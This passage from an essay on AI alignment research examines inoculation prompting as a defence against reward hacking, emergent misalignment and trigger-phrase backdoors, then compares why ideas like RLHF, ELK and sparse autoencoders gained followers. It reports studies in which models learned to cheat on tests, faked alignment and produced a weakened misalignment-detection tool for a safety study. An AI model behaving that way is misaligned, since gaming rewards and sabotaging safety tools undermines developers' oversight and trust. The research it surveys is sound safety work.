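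To inoculate the model, the developer keeps the training answers unchanged but instructs the model in every prompt to write code that passes the given test and fails on everything else. A model that follows instructions would then write something like the cheating answers anyway, so training on them should do little to change its general habits. Preventative steering works in much the same way, but adds a vector instead of an instruction.

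Wichers and colleagues offer a rough formula for the effect. Let *u* be how often the model cheats on ordinary prompts before training, *e* how often it cheats before training when the prompt asks it to, and *d* how often the training answers cheat. After training with the inoculation prompt, the rate of cheating on ordinary prompts should be about

u + k(d − e),

where *k* is the share of the training's effect that carries over from inoculated prompts to ordinary ones.

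Suppose every training answer is an example of cheating (d = 1), the model cheats 5% of the time unprompted (u = 0.05), and k is 1. An instruction that makes the untrained model cheat 90% of the time gives a final rate of 0.05 + (1 − 0.9) = 0.15. A weaker instruction that makes it cheat 30% of the time gives 0.05 + (1 − 0.3) = 0.75. Without any instruction, training would raise the rate to 1. A developer can therefore compare instructions before training by checking which one makes the untrained model cheat most often.

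The formula also applies to traits the developer wants the model to learn, so inoculation can suppress those too. In one experiment, the training answers were both playful and brief, and the group inoculated against brevity. The model learned hardly any brevity but almost as much playfulness as it would have without inoculation. In another, the answers were empathetic and playful, and inoculating against playfulness also prevented the model from learning empathy. Playful answers tend to be empathetic, so the instruction had brought out both.

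### Two groups and one name

The two groups found out about each other so late that, according to the announcement, it no longer made sense to merge the projects. They kept separate papers but agreed to release them together and use a common name, which came from Daniel Tan's group. The announcement's writer was grateful that everyone had cared more about the work's impact than about personal credit. Without the agreement, the field might have had two names for one technique and an argument about who had it first.

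The table lists the authors' affiliations, as given in Tan and colleagues' paper and in Wichers and colleagues' post on Anthropic's blog. Some of Tan's co-authors list two affiliations.

| | Tan and colleagues (7 authors) | Wichers and colleagues (11 authors) |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | None | Anthropic (2) |
| Fellowships | None listed | MATS (5), Anthropic Fellows (2) |
| Nonprofits | Center on Long-Term Risk (6) | Redwood Research (1), Constellation (1) |
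| Government | UK AI Security Institute (1) | None |
| Universities | University College London, McGill | None listed |

The groups had no author in common, but they had ties to each other. Tan and one of his co-authors, Niels Warncke, had also worked on the emergent misalignment paper. Tan's group thanked Samuel Marks of Anthropic, the last author of the other paper, for feedback. Marks's co-authors included Fabien Roger, whose experiments had cast doubt on CCS, and Alex Mallen, first author of the work on quirky models. Three members of the Wichers group were also working with Alexander Turner, who had started the work on steering GPT-2, on a version of the technique for reinforcement learning.

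Because of these ties, the two papers are weaker independent confirmation than their simultaneous release might suggest. They did cover different ground, with Tan's group looking at a wider range of unwanted traits and Wichers and colleagues checking more carefully that models still learned the intended skill.

### What the two papers found

Tan and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-4.1, which outsiders can fine-tune through OpenAI's API. In their simplest experiment, they rewrote the answers to school math problems in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers learned to do both. When the group put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the trained model answered in English, still often in capitals. Inoculating against capitals instead produced a model that answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

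They then tried a single prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. It greatly reduced the misalignment in every case, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data. One of the datasets contains only harmless but eccentric tastes in art, music and literature, such as out-of-tune recorder solos, and it isn't obvious why training on these should make a model hostile. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model associates such answers with some malice, and that the prompt provides another explanation for it.

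The meaning of the prompt mattered a great deal. A prompt stating that the model's code often contained subtle errors worked, but a closely matched prompt about writing code that didn't mention errors did not. The group also built a dataset of 12,000 examples, half of which contained insecure code and a trigger phrase, so that the model would become misaligned only when the phrase appeared. Telling this model that it was malicious had much less effect than telling it that it was malicious only when the user's message contained an unusual token. Developers can use the second prompt without knowing the trigger or finding the poisoned examples.

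Wichers and colleagues tested small open-weight models in four settings. In one, they trained the base version of Qwen 2 only on solutions that cheated at coding problems. With two of the four inoculation prompts, it still solved more problems properly than it had before training, probably because a model can learn syntax and how to follow instructions even from bad solutions. In the other settings, a classifier of restaurant reviews learned from its training data to rely on a misleading cue, a mathematics assistant learned to agree with the user, and a writer of Reddit replies learned to be abusive as well as persuasive. Inoculation helped in all three, but small changes in wording could weaken it. One of the better prompts for the mathematics assistant told the model to "behave" as if the user's solution were right, and replacing "behave" with "respond" made the prompt much less effective.

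In four of five tests, the prompts that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to inoculate better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The exception was Qwen 2 on coding problems, where none of the instructions made the untrained model cheat, yet they worked as inoculation prompts. If k were 1, the formula would predict no benefit from them. Wichers and colleagues attribute this result to the base model's poor grasp of instructions. Another possibility is that k was low, and the model had learned to cheat mainly when the prompt asked for it. That can't fully explain the result, because four unrelated instructions, such as one not to write any C#, worked much worse.

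### Questions from forum readers

Comments on the announcement led to a change in one of the papers. Wichers and colleagues had found that inoculation did not significantly harm a model's performance when the training data was clean, meaning it contained no cheating. Readers worried that such training would teach a model to ignore instructions, because it would see requests to cheat followed by honest answers. One of the researchers replied that a preliminary test had shown no such harm, but ran further tests. Inoculation on clean coding data did not affect how well the model followed instructions, but on clean Reddit data it made the model worse at following them. The researcher added the Reddit result to the paper.

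The two groups also disagreed about how well inoculation works on mixed data. Tan's results on the trigger phrase suggested that a prompt has to describe all the training examples accurately, so inoculation would work much less well on a half-clean dataset. But a researcher from the other group had inoculated every example in a half-clean set of coding solutions, including the honest ones, and it had worked well. They agreed that someone should follow this up. The answer would matter to a company because nobody can label every example in a large training run.

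Another participant in the project had changed his mind about why the technique works. The original theory was that training would no longer teach the model to defy instructions, because the instructions now matched what it was rewarded for. He had come to think that the prompt mainly makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training does not push it to cheat more. He was therefore less hopeful about a more ambitious version, in which a developer tells an already aligned model once, in general terms, to do whatever earns reward, and it stays aligned throughout training. The coding experiments were consistent with his doubts, because general instructions had worked less well than specific ones.

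### Use in Claude

Both October papers covered only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates fixed answers. Reinforcement learning is more worrying because the model finds its own ways to earn reward and may discover cheats that nobody put in the data. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this case in a November 2025 paper on reward hacking.

The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes the experiment. The researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to trick its reward and then trained it in real programming environments. It learned to cheat and also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors and pretend to be aligned. When they asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. RLHF only partly corrected this. Afterward the model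 behaved well in chat but remained misaligned on programming tasks, a kind of failure that is easy to miss.

During training, the researchers also varied the system prompt's instructions about cheating. Models given strict warnings against it became far more misaligned than models given permission or encouragement. This fits the explanation for the educational prompts, since cheating defies the developer only when the developer has forbidden it.

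According to The Decoder, Anthropic says it already uses the technique "during real Claude training as a backstop", to keep undetected reward hacks from leading to something more dangerous. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that Anthropic's risk reports also disclose its use in training two later models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 is a commercial model, so Anthropic has adopted the technique in the same sense that OpenAI adopted RLHF. The public evidence covers only Anthropic, but other labs could add a sentence to their training prompts without outsiders noticing.

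It is harder to say how much inoculation prompting has shaped Claude's behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) summarises Anthropic's alignment training as three steps: training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, fine-tuning on careful answers to difficult questions, and reinforcement learning in varied environments. Inoculation prompting is not one of these steps, although a developer could use it during reinforcement learning.

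One of their methods is nearly the reverse of inoculation prompting. They added instructions to the prompt to get better answers to ethical dilemmas, then removed the instructions before training on the answers. The model is therefore trained on good behaviour that the prompt didn't request, and presumably learns it as a default. On tests that give a model an incentive to commit blackmail or sabotage, the best version reduced misaligned behaviour from 22% to about 3%. Simply training on answers that avoided the bad action reduced it only to 15%.

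### Behaviour that comes back

Some of the doubts came from people who had worked on the technique. The January 2026 LessWrong post *how hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* points out that the tasks in the October papers were quite simple. Its author had wanted to include a dataset of more realistic reward hacks, which caused deeper misalignment, in the inoculation paper. None of the prompts they tried gave a clean reduction, so those results were left out, and readers in October saw somewhat more favorable evidence than the researchers had.

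A more common worry is that an inoculated model still has the bad habit but shows it only in response to certain prompts. Tan and colleagues reported that a suitable prompt could bring misalignment back fairly easily. The subtitle of the version accepted at the ICLR conference used "can reduce trait expression" where the original had used "suppress".

Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation on training data that led models to identify as Hitler. They inoculated the models with a prompt about answering personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might. Without a system prompt, none of the inoculated models claimed to be Hitler, and only 2% of their answers were misaligned, compared with 11% for models without inoculation. When the researchers put the inoculation prompt back, the models claimed to be Hitler 90% of the time. Some other test prompts raised the share of misaligned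 answers to 13%. When models were inoculated with a different prompt, even telling them to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant significantly increased misalignment.

That last result is a particular problem for a company, because its customers write system prompts of this kind. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial way to anticipate it. A prompt tends to bring back more of the behaviour when the activations it produces are closer to those produced by the inoculation prompt. Similarity in activations predicted this better than similarity in wording, so a developer might compare activations to look for dangerous prompts before release.

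Warncke and Maxime Riché, who both co-authored Tan's paper, have raised a more basic objection. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* reports that they attribute part of inoculation's effect to using any fixed prompt in training. A model that sees the same sentence before every example may tie everything it learns to that sentence, including the skills the developer wants. In the formula, k would then be low for both good and bad behaviour, and a researcher who tested only for the bad behaviour would overrate the method. The results with unrelated prompts in the October papers are evidence against this being the full explanation, but Riché and Warncke claim only that it is part of the explanation.

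Results from reinforcement learning are mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models exploited a loophole almost every time during training, when the prompt pointed it out, but almost never after the researchers removed that instruction. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports much weaker protection on coding tasks. Without a countermeasure, a model cheated 49.8% of the time under the prompt used in training. With inoculation, the average rate was between 23% and 45%, depending on the test prompt, with wide margins of error. The tasks may account for much of the difference. *Countdown-Code* uses an arithmetic puzzle with a built-in loophole, so the researchers could describe the cheat exactly.

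### Proposed replacements

Other researchers have tried to fix the idea's faults. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) deals with the mixed data that had divided the two original groups. Its method uses the inoculation prompt only on examples that show the unwanted trait, and adds clean examples with other prompts, some of which give the opposite instruction. This contrast encourages the model to learn which instruction goes with the bad behaviour. The same researchers also tested a version in which the inoculation prompt names a password that the developer can block once the model is in use.

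*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The paper reports that prompts often failed to bring out the bad behaviour they were meant to inoculate against, possibly because the model refused harmful requests. If so, inoculation prompting could become harder to use as models start out safer. After trying ten rewordings, the researchers settled on a prompt that told the model to play a villainous adviser.

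*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves the inoculation to an earlier stage of training. In models later fine-tuned on risky advice, this early inoculation reduced misaligned answers from 49% to 21% on questions like those in the training data, and from 41% to 17% on other questions. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on the first kind of question and about equally well on the second, and the researchers don't present their method as a straightforward replacement for it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on synthetic documents did not inoculate a model against the misalignment that comes from reward hacking.

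So far none of these has clearly displaced the original. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) calls inoculation prompting the leading defence against emergent misalignment, in an appendix about how to stop the behaviour from coming back. More than 30 later forum posts link to the October announcement, and at least seven mention inoculation in their titles. Much of the follow-up work is critical, as it was for sparse autoencoders, but in this case a lab had already begun using the method when the criticism appeared.

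### The part played by lab co-authors

Betley and colleagues published their result in February 2025. Anthropic's statement about Claude came nine months later, about six weeks after the two papers on inoculation prompting. By comparison, RLHF took nearly five years to reach InstructGPT.

The six-week figure overstates the speed of adoption, because people at Anthropic knew about the technique before the public did. The Wichers paper's list of contributions credits two Anthropic Fellows, Nevan Wichers with the main experiments and Aram Ebtekar with the theory. Three authors from MATS developed the proof of concept. Fellows therefore did most of the work, but Marks and Roger, the two Anthropic employees, advised the project and helped revise the paper, and could tell colleagues about the technique at any point. Anthropic had also supported the work on preventative steering, so the idea of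 supplying a bad trait during training was already familiar there.

Tan's group, which had no author at a lab, arrived at the same technique and gave it its current name. Anthropic might well have tried inoculation prompting after reading the group's paper alone, since adding a sentence to training prompts takes almost no work and Marks had already given the group feedback. So the other paper's lab co-authors probably affected when Anthropic adopted the idea more than whether it did. Anthropic's training environments would have been harder to replace. Neither October paper had tested the technique in reinforcement learning, and an outside group could not have checked whether it worked in the environments that Anthropic uses for Claude.

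## Competing explanations of why some ideas gain followers

Anthropic was using inoculation prompting within weeks of its publication, while hardly anyone outside ARC kept working on ELK as ARC had posed it. Some people in the field explain such differences by saying that researchers avoid hard problems or that funders reward quick results. Others think that ideas spread when newcomers can test them or learn them in person, or when the ideas help a lab's business. Some ideas may also just be better than others. Several of these explanations usually predict the same thing, so the most useful cases for comparing them are those where their predictions differ.

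### Looking under the streetlight

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment theorist John Wentworth compares most alignment researchers to the drunk in the joke who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there. He thinks they choose problems they can make progress on over problems that humanity has to solve to survive.

His main argument is about who stays in the field. Alice and Bob, two new graduates, each join through a fellowship or a short grant. Alice spends a few months on ELK, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets some small results, so he continues and his funders keep supporting him.

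The effect doesn't have to be strong to change a field. Suppose 100 people start on each problem, and at every renewal 80% of those on the easy problem continue, compared with 50% of those on the hard one. After four renewals, 41 people are still working on the easy problem and 6 on the hard one. Wentworth points out that this would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones to work on. His model can therefore explain why people gather around an idea, but it can't show that they are wasting their time, which he asks readers to take mostly as given.

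He adds a psychological explanation. Carol, a third newcomer, realises that tampering with sensors can make a failure undetectable, and wonders whether anyone could solve ELK without trusting the sensors. She sees no way to begin, and within seconds she turns back to something easier. Later she finds a justification, such as that an easier version of the problem is still useful. This explanation is hard to test, because someone who flinches from a problem and someone who simplifies it on purpose may write the same paper. One critic replied that adding assumptions and solving easier versions first are standard ways to solve problems.

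The same critic argued that theorists don't agree on which parts of alignment are hard. Christiano, for instance, once published a list of 27 disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. If most people are wrong about where the difficulty lies, someone who insists on working on the hard parts may spend years on an irrelevant problem. The critic guessed that persisting with failing agendas had harmed the field as much as streetlighting had. The example was decision theory, which by the critic's uncertain estimate once took about 30% of researchers' time. The critic also believed that MIRI had concentrated on decision theory partly because it was the easiest problem to hire for, which would itself be a form of streetlighting.

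Another commenter objected to writing off the whole field, since most work in any field is bad and a few people make progress anyway. Wentworth agreed about other fields but replied that in alignment the bad work was what spread. The commenter answered that popularity had long been a bad guide in research on making AI more capable, too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and an early paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size, went almost unnoticed. Wentworth then made an exception for interpretability, where he thought the pressures were not too bad. The exception is strange given his theory, since sparse autoencoders, an interpretability method, gave newcomers quick results whether or not the method was useful.

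### The background of recruits

Wentworth blames recruitment for much of this. In his view, most newcomers come through university clubs linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. He thinks these newcomers are ordinary science and engineering students who lack the background to make progress on the hard problems. He would rather recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc and have them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

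Someone from MATS replied that only about 20% of fellows in the previous four or so programmes had been undergraduates, and that about half of those accepted were working professionals. In the latest round, student groups had ranked sixth among the main sources of applicants, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, an introductory course, LessWrong and a careers service. These numbers cover one programme, but it is the first one Wentworth mentions in his story.

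Recruits may also lack interest in existential risk or an understanding of it. In *Simon Lermen's Shortform*, Lermen writes that MATS fellows have improved according to mentors' feedback, coding tests and acceptance rates, but that people strongly motivated by existential risk were the exception in both cohorts he took part in. He quotes Oliver Habryka as saying that half the participants in a programme couldn't really explain at the end why AI might be an existential risk, and thinks this is "sadly somewhat true". A commenter on Wentworth's essay similarly thought that people who never ask what would make superintelligent AI safe were much more common than people who flinch, though hiring physicists wouldn't fix that by itself.

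It is also unclear whether physicists do better. Wentworth relies on his own experience, including his impressions of people at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. One reader asked whether physicists had made progress on the hard problems or had only spent longer looking at them. An ILIAD organiser was flattered by the praise but rejected the essay's sweeping dismissals and defended sparse autoencoders and debate as worthwhile.

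### Short grants and visible results

Several of Wentworth's critics accepted that streetlighting happens but blamed incentives, since a researcher on a six-month grant soon needs something to show in the next application. One commenter said they would have stopped chasing papers sooner without short grants. Another had burned out from trying to get something done without stopping to think about direction. Someone from MATS agreed that fellows shouldn't have to compete for grants so early, and wanted funding that would let some of them explore for a year or two.

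The comments include a small example of the problem. A doctoral student in physics asked how to find out whether they could contribute to alignment. Their only lead was to apply to MATS, but they feared this would lead to streetlight research, meaning work on problems chosen because they are easy rather than important. One person told them to start from scratch and study the existing field from a distance, as an anthropologist would. Another said that even a useless fellowship project would teach them about the field and let them argue with people in it. A third replied that such a project would use up the student's energy and create social pressure to continue with the same kind of research.

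Funders can reasonably reply that both good and bad work may show no visible results for years, and an outsider can't easily tell them apart. The critic who questioned Wentworth's account of the hard problems suggested making those problems easier to study and paying more to researchers whose results are hard to display.

The Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) contest is the closest thing to a test of whether money attracts people to an idea, because the Alignment Research Center (ARC) paid people directly to think about a hard problem without running experiments. The contest drew many entries, so money can direct attention to such a problem. But interest faded after it ended, and few entries went beyond what ARC had already considered, so more prizes of the same kind probably would not have led to a solution. Grants lasting several years might have done more, but nobody tried them on ELK at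 a comparable scale.

### Ideas that newcomers can test

A more favourable explanation of the same behaviour is that people choose problems where they can find out whether they are wrong. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls ELK a useful conceptual contribution but is sceptical of Christiano's later work on heuristic arguments. It argues that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often guided by intuition and crude tricks, and that progress in alignment will therefore probably come the same way. Yann LeCun made a broader version of this argument in a 2017 post quoted by one of Wentworth's readers, observing that the telescope came before the theory of optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics.

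This explanation and Wentworth's selection model both predict that many researchers will work on problems that give quick results. Their predictions differ when the results are bad. Researchers who only need something to show should continue as long as they can publish, but if researchers are learning from experiments, some should leave. Sparse autoencoders provide evidence for both explanations, since DeepMind's team gave them lower priority after a simple probe outperformed them, but the number of studies stayed high.

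Quick feedback can also mislead, as the standard scores for sparse autoencoders did. Theorists also object that tests on today's models may not show what a much more capable system would do. This objection matters most for ELK, which is about cases that people can't check.

### Feynman diagrams and the people who taught them

Even good ideas can be hard to learn from a text. David Kaiser's *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams* (2005) describes an example from physics that eventually became a great success.

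In the 1940s, physicists could not get reliable answers from quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how charged particles interact with light. Two electrons repel each other by exchanging any number of photons, the particles of light, and a physicist has to add up all the possibilities. Each extra photon brings in a factor of about 1/137, so the first few terms should be enough, but even those could run to hundreds of expressions, some of them infinite. Richard Feynman drew a small picture for each possibility and gave rules for translating it into mathematics. There are nine pictures for the exchange of two photons, and a physicist who has drawn all nine knows that no term is missing.

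Kaiser writes that Feynman's diagrams "did not spread on their own". Feynman presented them to 28 theorists at a private meeting in 1948, late in the day, after Julian Schwinger had lectured for hours on a different solution. Nobody seemed able to follow him, and Kaiser shows that the confusion lasted for years. Hans Bethe, an expert on the theory who worked with Feynman at Cornell, repeatedly asked him for coaching. In 1950, a graduate student and two postdocs exchanged long letters because they kept getting different answers to the same calculation. As late as 1953, a Stanford professor thought it worth mentioning in a recommendation letter that his student understood the diagrams.

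He gives most of the credit to Freeman Dyson, a younger physicist who spent much of 1948 talking to Feynman, including on a drive across the United States. Dyson derived the rules and explained them in a form that others could use, then moved to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the institute had just increased its number of theory postdocs by 60%. Its new building wasn't finished, so the postdocs shared one large office when Dyson arrived. They learned the method there and took it to their next jobs. Physics Today's *Drawing Theories Apart*, a review of Kaiser's book, says that people learn skills like this more easily from each other than from articles.

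Fellowships do something similar for alignment, which suggests one reason ARC's search for explanations has stayed inside ARC. Even a theorist who worked there never finished a public description of it, so outsiders had nobody in Dyson's role. But personal contact isn't enough. There was plenty of it around ELK in Berkeley in early 2022, yet few people went on to work on the original problem. People who learned ELK came away with a good understanding of why various proposals fail, but not with a procedure they could apply to new problems, as Dyson's postdocs could to new calculations.

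Feynman's diagrams also worked, which limits the comparison with ARC's theory. Two physicists used them for a difficult calculation in 1949. Others found algebraic mistakes in it eight years later, but correcting them changed only the fifth decimal place. ARC can't yet check its theory in this way. Still, correctness alone doesn't explain why so many physicists adopted the diagrams, because Schwinger's method also removed the infinities.

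### What labs want from alignment research

Wentworth tells a separate story about labs. The head of an AI company wants to win the race to build powerful AI but also needs a safety strategy. One adviser believes alignment is too hard to allow racing, while another has views that might permit it on a generous reading. The company adopts a distorted version of the second adviser's views that favors racing even more. Wentworth calls the executive Sam and the advisers Eliezer and Paul, obvious references to real people, but he gives no evidence that any company made its decision this way.

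His account is about which theory of risk a company endorses, but the cases covered here are about techniques, for which there is better evidence. RLHF gave OpenAI a product that customers preferred, and inoculation prompting gave Anthropic an inexpensive defence against reward hacking. Labs also have models and training environments that outsiders can't use, so an idea that needs testing at full scale may have to wait until someone at a lab is interested.

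Researchers don't yet have a complete solution to alignment. One forum user thought labs would surely use one if they were given it, and that may be true. With a partial solution, though, a lab has to weigh a benefit it can't easily measure against the cost of changing how it trains its models, which favours techniques that cost almost nothing.

### The quality of the idea

The simplest explanation is that some ideas gain few followers because they have little merit or because nobody can make progress on them. ELK's worst-case problem may have no solution, and ARC's staff gave their own programmes lower odds of success in 2025 than in 2021. Debate ran into the problem of obfuscated arguments within a few years. RLHF, by contrast, worked as its inventors said it would.

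People often have to judge an idea before anyone knows how good it is, and they may then judge its backers instead. For example, a researcher whom MIRI had once supported wrote in the comments on Wentworth's essay that after MIRI all but declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach like MIRI's was doomed. The researcher thought the failure was weaker evidence against the approach than people assumed, because MIRI had also been poorly organised and had paid too little attention to earlier research.

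Merit also explains late followers better than early ones. Someone who joined RLHF research after ChatGPT knew that the method worked, but someone who took up sparse autoencoders in 2023 couldn't have known whether they would beat a simple probe.

### Measurements of collaboration and checking

Nobody seems to have measured why alignment ideas spread, but three studies cover related questions. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to sort the papers into safety, which includes alignment, and ethics, which covers topics such as fairness and accountability. They then looked at who had written papers together, leaving out authors with only one paper.

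In the study, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same group. The other percentages imply that about 47 of every 100 collaborations were within safety, 36 within ethics and 17 across the two. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to group, about half of collaborations would still have been within a group, so the separation is real. But 51% of the authors in the network had a mixed record by the study's definition. The percentages fit a simple two-way split, so the calculation probably left these authors out or assigned each to one side. Leaving them out would make the groups look more isolated than they are.

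Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of these chains. This is weak evidence that a few people hold the two communities together, because the figure was still 52.9% when the labels were assigned at random. People with many co-authors are on most of the short routes through any such network, whatever the groups are. The distance between researchers is a better sign of separation, as 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

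Links between people may affect how ideas spread, as they did for Feynman diagrams, but this study didn't trace any idea from one person to another. It also left out preprints and the forums, so it missed much of the early work on ELK, steering and sparse autoencoders.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, including preprints from 35 safety labs and researchers. They had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. By this measure, 95.4% were disengaged, and only 59 tried to bridge the divide critically. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields. Yet a paper gets the lowest engagement score just for never mentioning the other field, as is normal for a technical paper on, say, reward models. The result shows that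 papers in each field rarely discuss the other, but not that researchers are avoiding each other.

A third study, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), coded ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study. None of them cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team test of its central claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers that cite such a check could still be as high as 27.8%, the upper limit of the 95% Wilson confidence interval. Navaie also did all the coding alone. The full study will cover at least 30 papers and add a second coder.

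The measure's timing is a bigger problem than its sample size, because a new paper can hardly cite replications of itself. Other researchers retested CCS within months and sparse autoencoders within a few years, too late for the original papers to mention. Navaie's result shows that researchers seldom arrange an outside check before publishing. To find out how often claims get checked at all, someone would have to track each claim after publication.

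### The cases side by side

The table compares eight ideas on the features that should matter if these explanations are right. "Latent-knowledge probes" covers CCS and the experiments that followed it, and "ARC's explanations" refers to ARC's work on heuristic arguments and anomaly detection.

| Idea | Cheap experiment | Shared code or other material | Mentors | Lab co-authors | Commercial benefit | Outcome |
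|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | In simulators, but not on GPT-3 | Published method, private GPT-3 weights | Senior lab staff | From the start | Large | Adoption |
| Debate | Only toy versions in 2018 | Published rules and proofs | A small group, mostly tied to the inventors | From the start | None shown | Follow-up work, no known adoption |
| ELK as ARC posed it | None, only arguments | Worked examples on paper | ARC, during the contest | None | None | Great attention, little follow-up work |
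| Latent-knowledge probes | Yes | Open-weight models | Several research groups | Later | Possible, for monitoring | Much follow-up work |
| ARC's explanations | Only of a simplified version | Few public descriptions | ARC only | None | None yet | Little follow-up work |
| Activation steering | Yes | Notebook, open-weight models | MATS, Anthropic Fellows | Later | Possible | Much follow-up work, no known adoption |
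| Sparse autoencoders | Yes, with ready-made ones | Code, trained autoencoders, website | MATS and others | Later, at three labs | Some, in a tool for inspecting models | Very large following, then doubts |
| Inoculation prompting | Yes | The prompts themselves | MATS, Anthropic Fellows | On one of the first two papers | Likely, at almost no cost | Follow-up work and adoption |

Eight cases are too few to separate the effects of five features that often occur together. All eight ideas also became well known enough to leave a record. The table leaves out forgotten ideas that had a cheap experiment and a good mentor, so it can't show how often those advantages are enough.

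Some pairs of rows are still informative. ELK and the probes share a subject and some of the same people, but only the probes gave newcomers something to run. This supports the feedback explanation, and also Wentworth's, since he would say these researchers had moved to an easier problem. Merit explains the difference less well, because people moved on before anyone had shown that the original problem was hopeless.

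RLHF and debate had the same inventors and came from the same lab, so access to a lab can't explain why only RLHF reached customers. Its commercial benefit can explain this, as can the fact that it worked with the models of its time. Debate is also a poor example of the easy problem in Wentworth's story, because Bob could have got results more quickly from steering or autoencoders, which both attracted more newcomers than debate did.

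Turner's team began work on steering with a grant and an old public model, which is evidence against the view that an idea needs a mentor or a lab to get started. ARC's explanations have almost none of the advantages in the table, so their small following fits all the competing accounts equally well.

Merit has the most trouble explaining the interest in sparse autoencoders, because many followers arrived before anyone had thoroughly compared autoencoders with simple probes. Commercial benefit doesn't explain the early interest either, since three labs invested before there was much to sell. Shared tools and experiments that needed few resources explain it better. But inoculation prompting had those too, along with mentors and lab co-authors, and it was used in training a released model within months, while no lab has disclosed using autoencoders that way. A likely reason is that autoencoders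 produce a description of a model that someone must then interpret and act on, while inoculation prompting changes the training itself.
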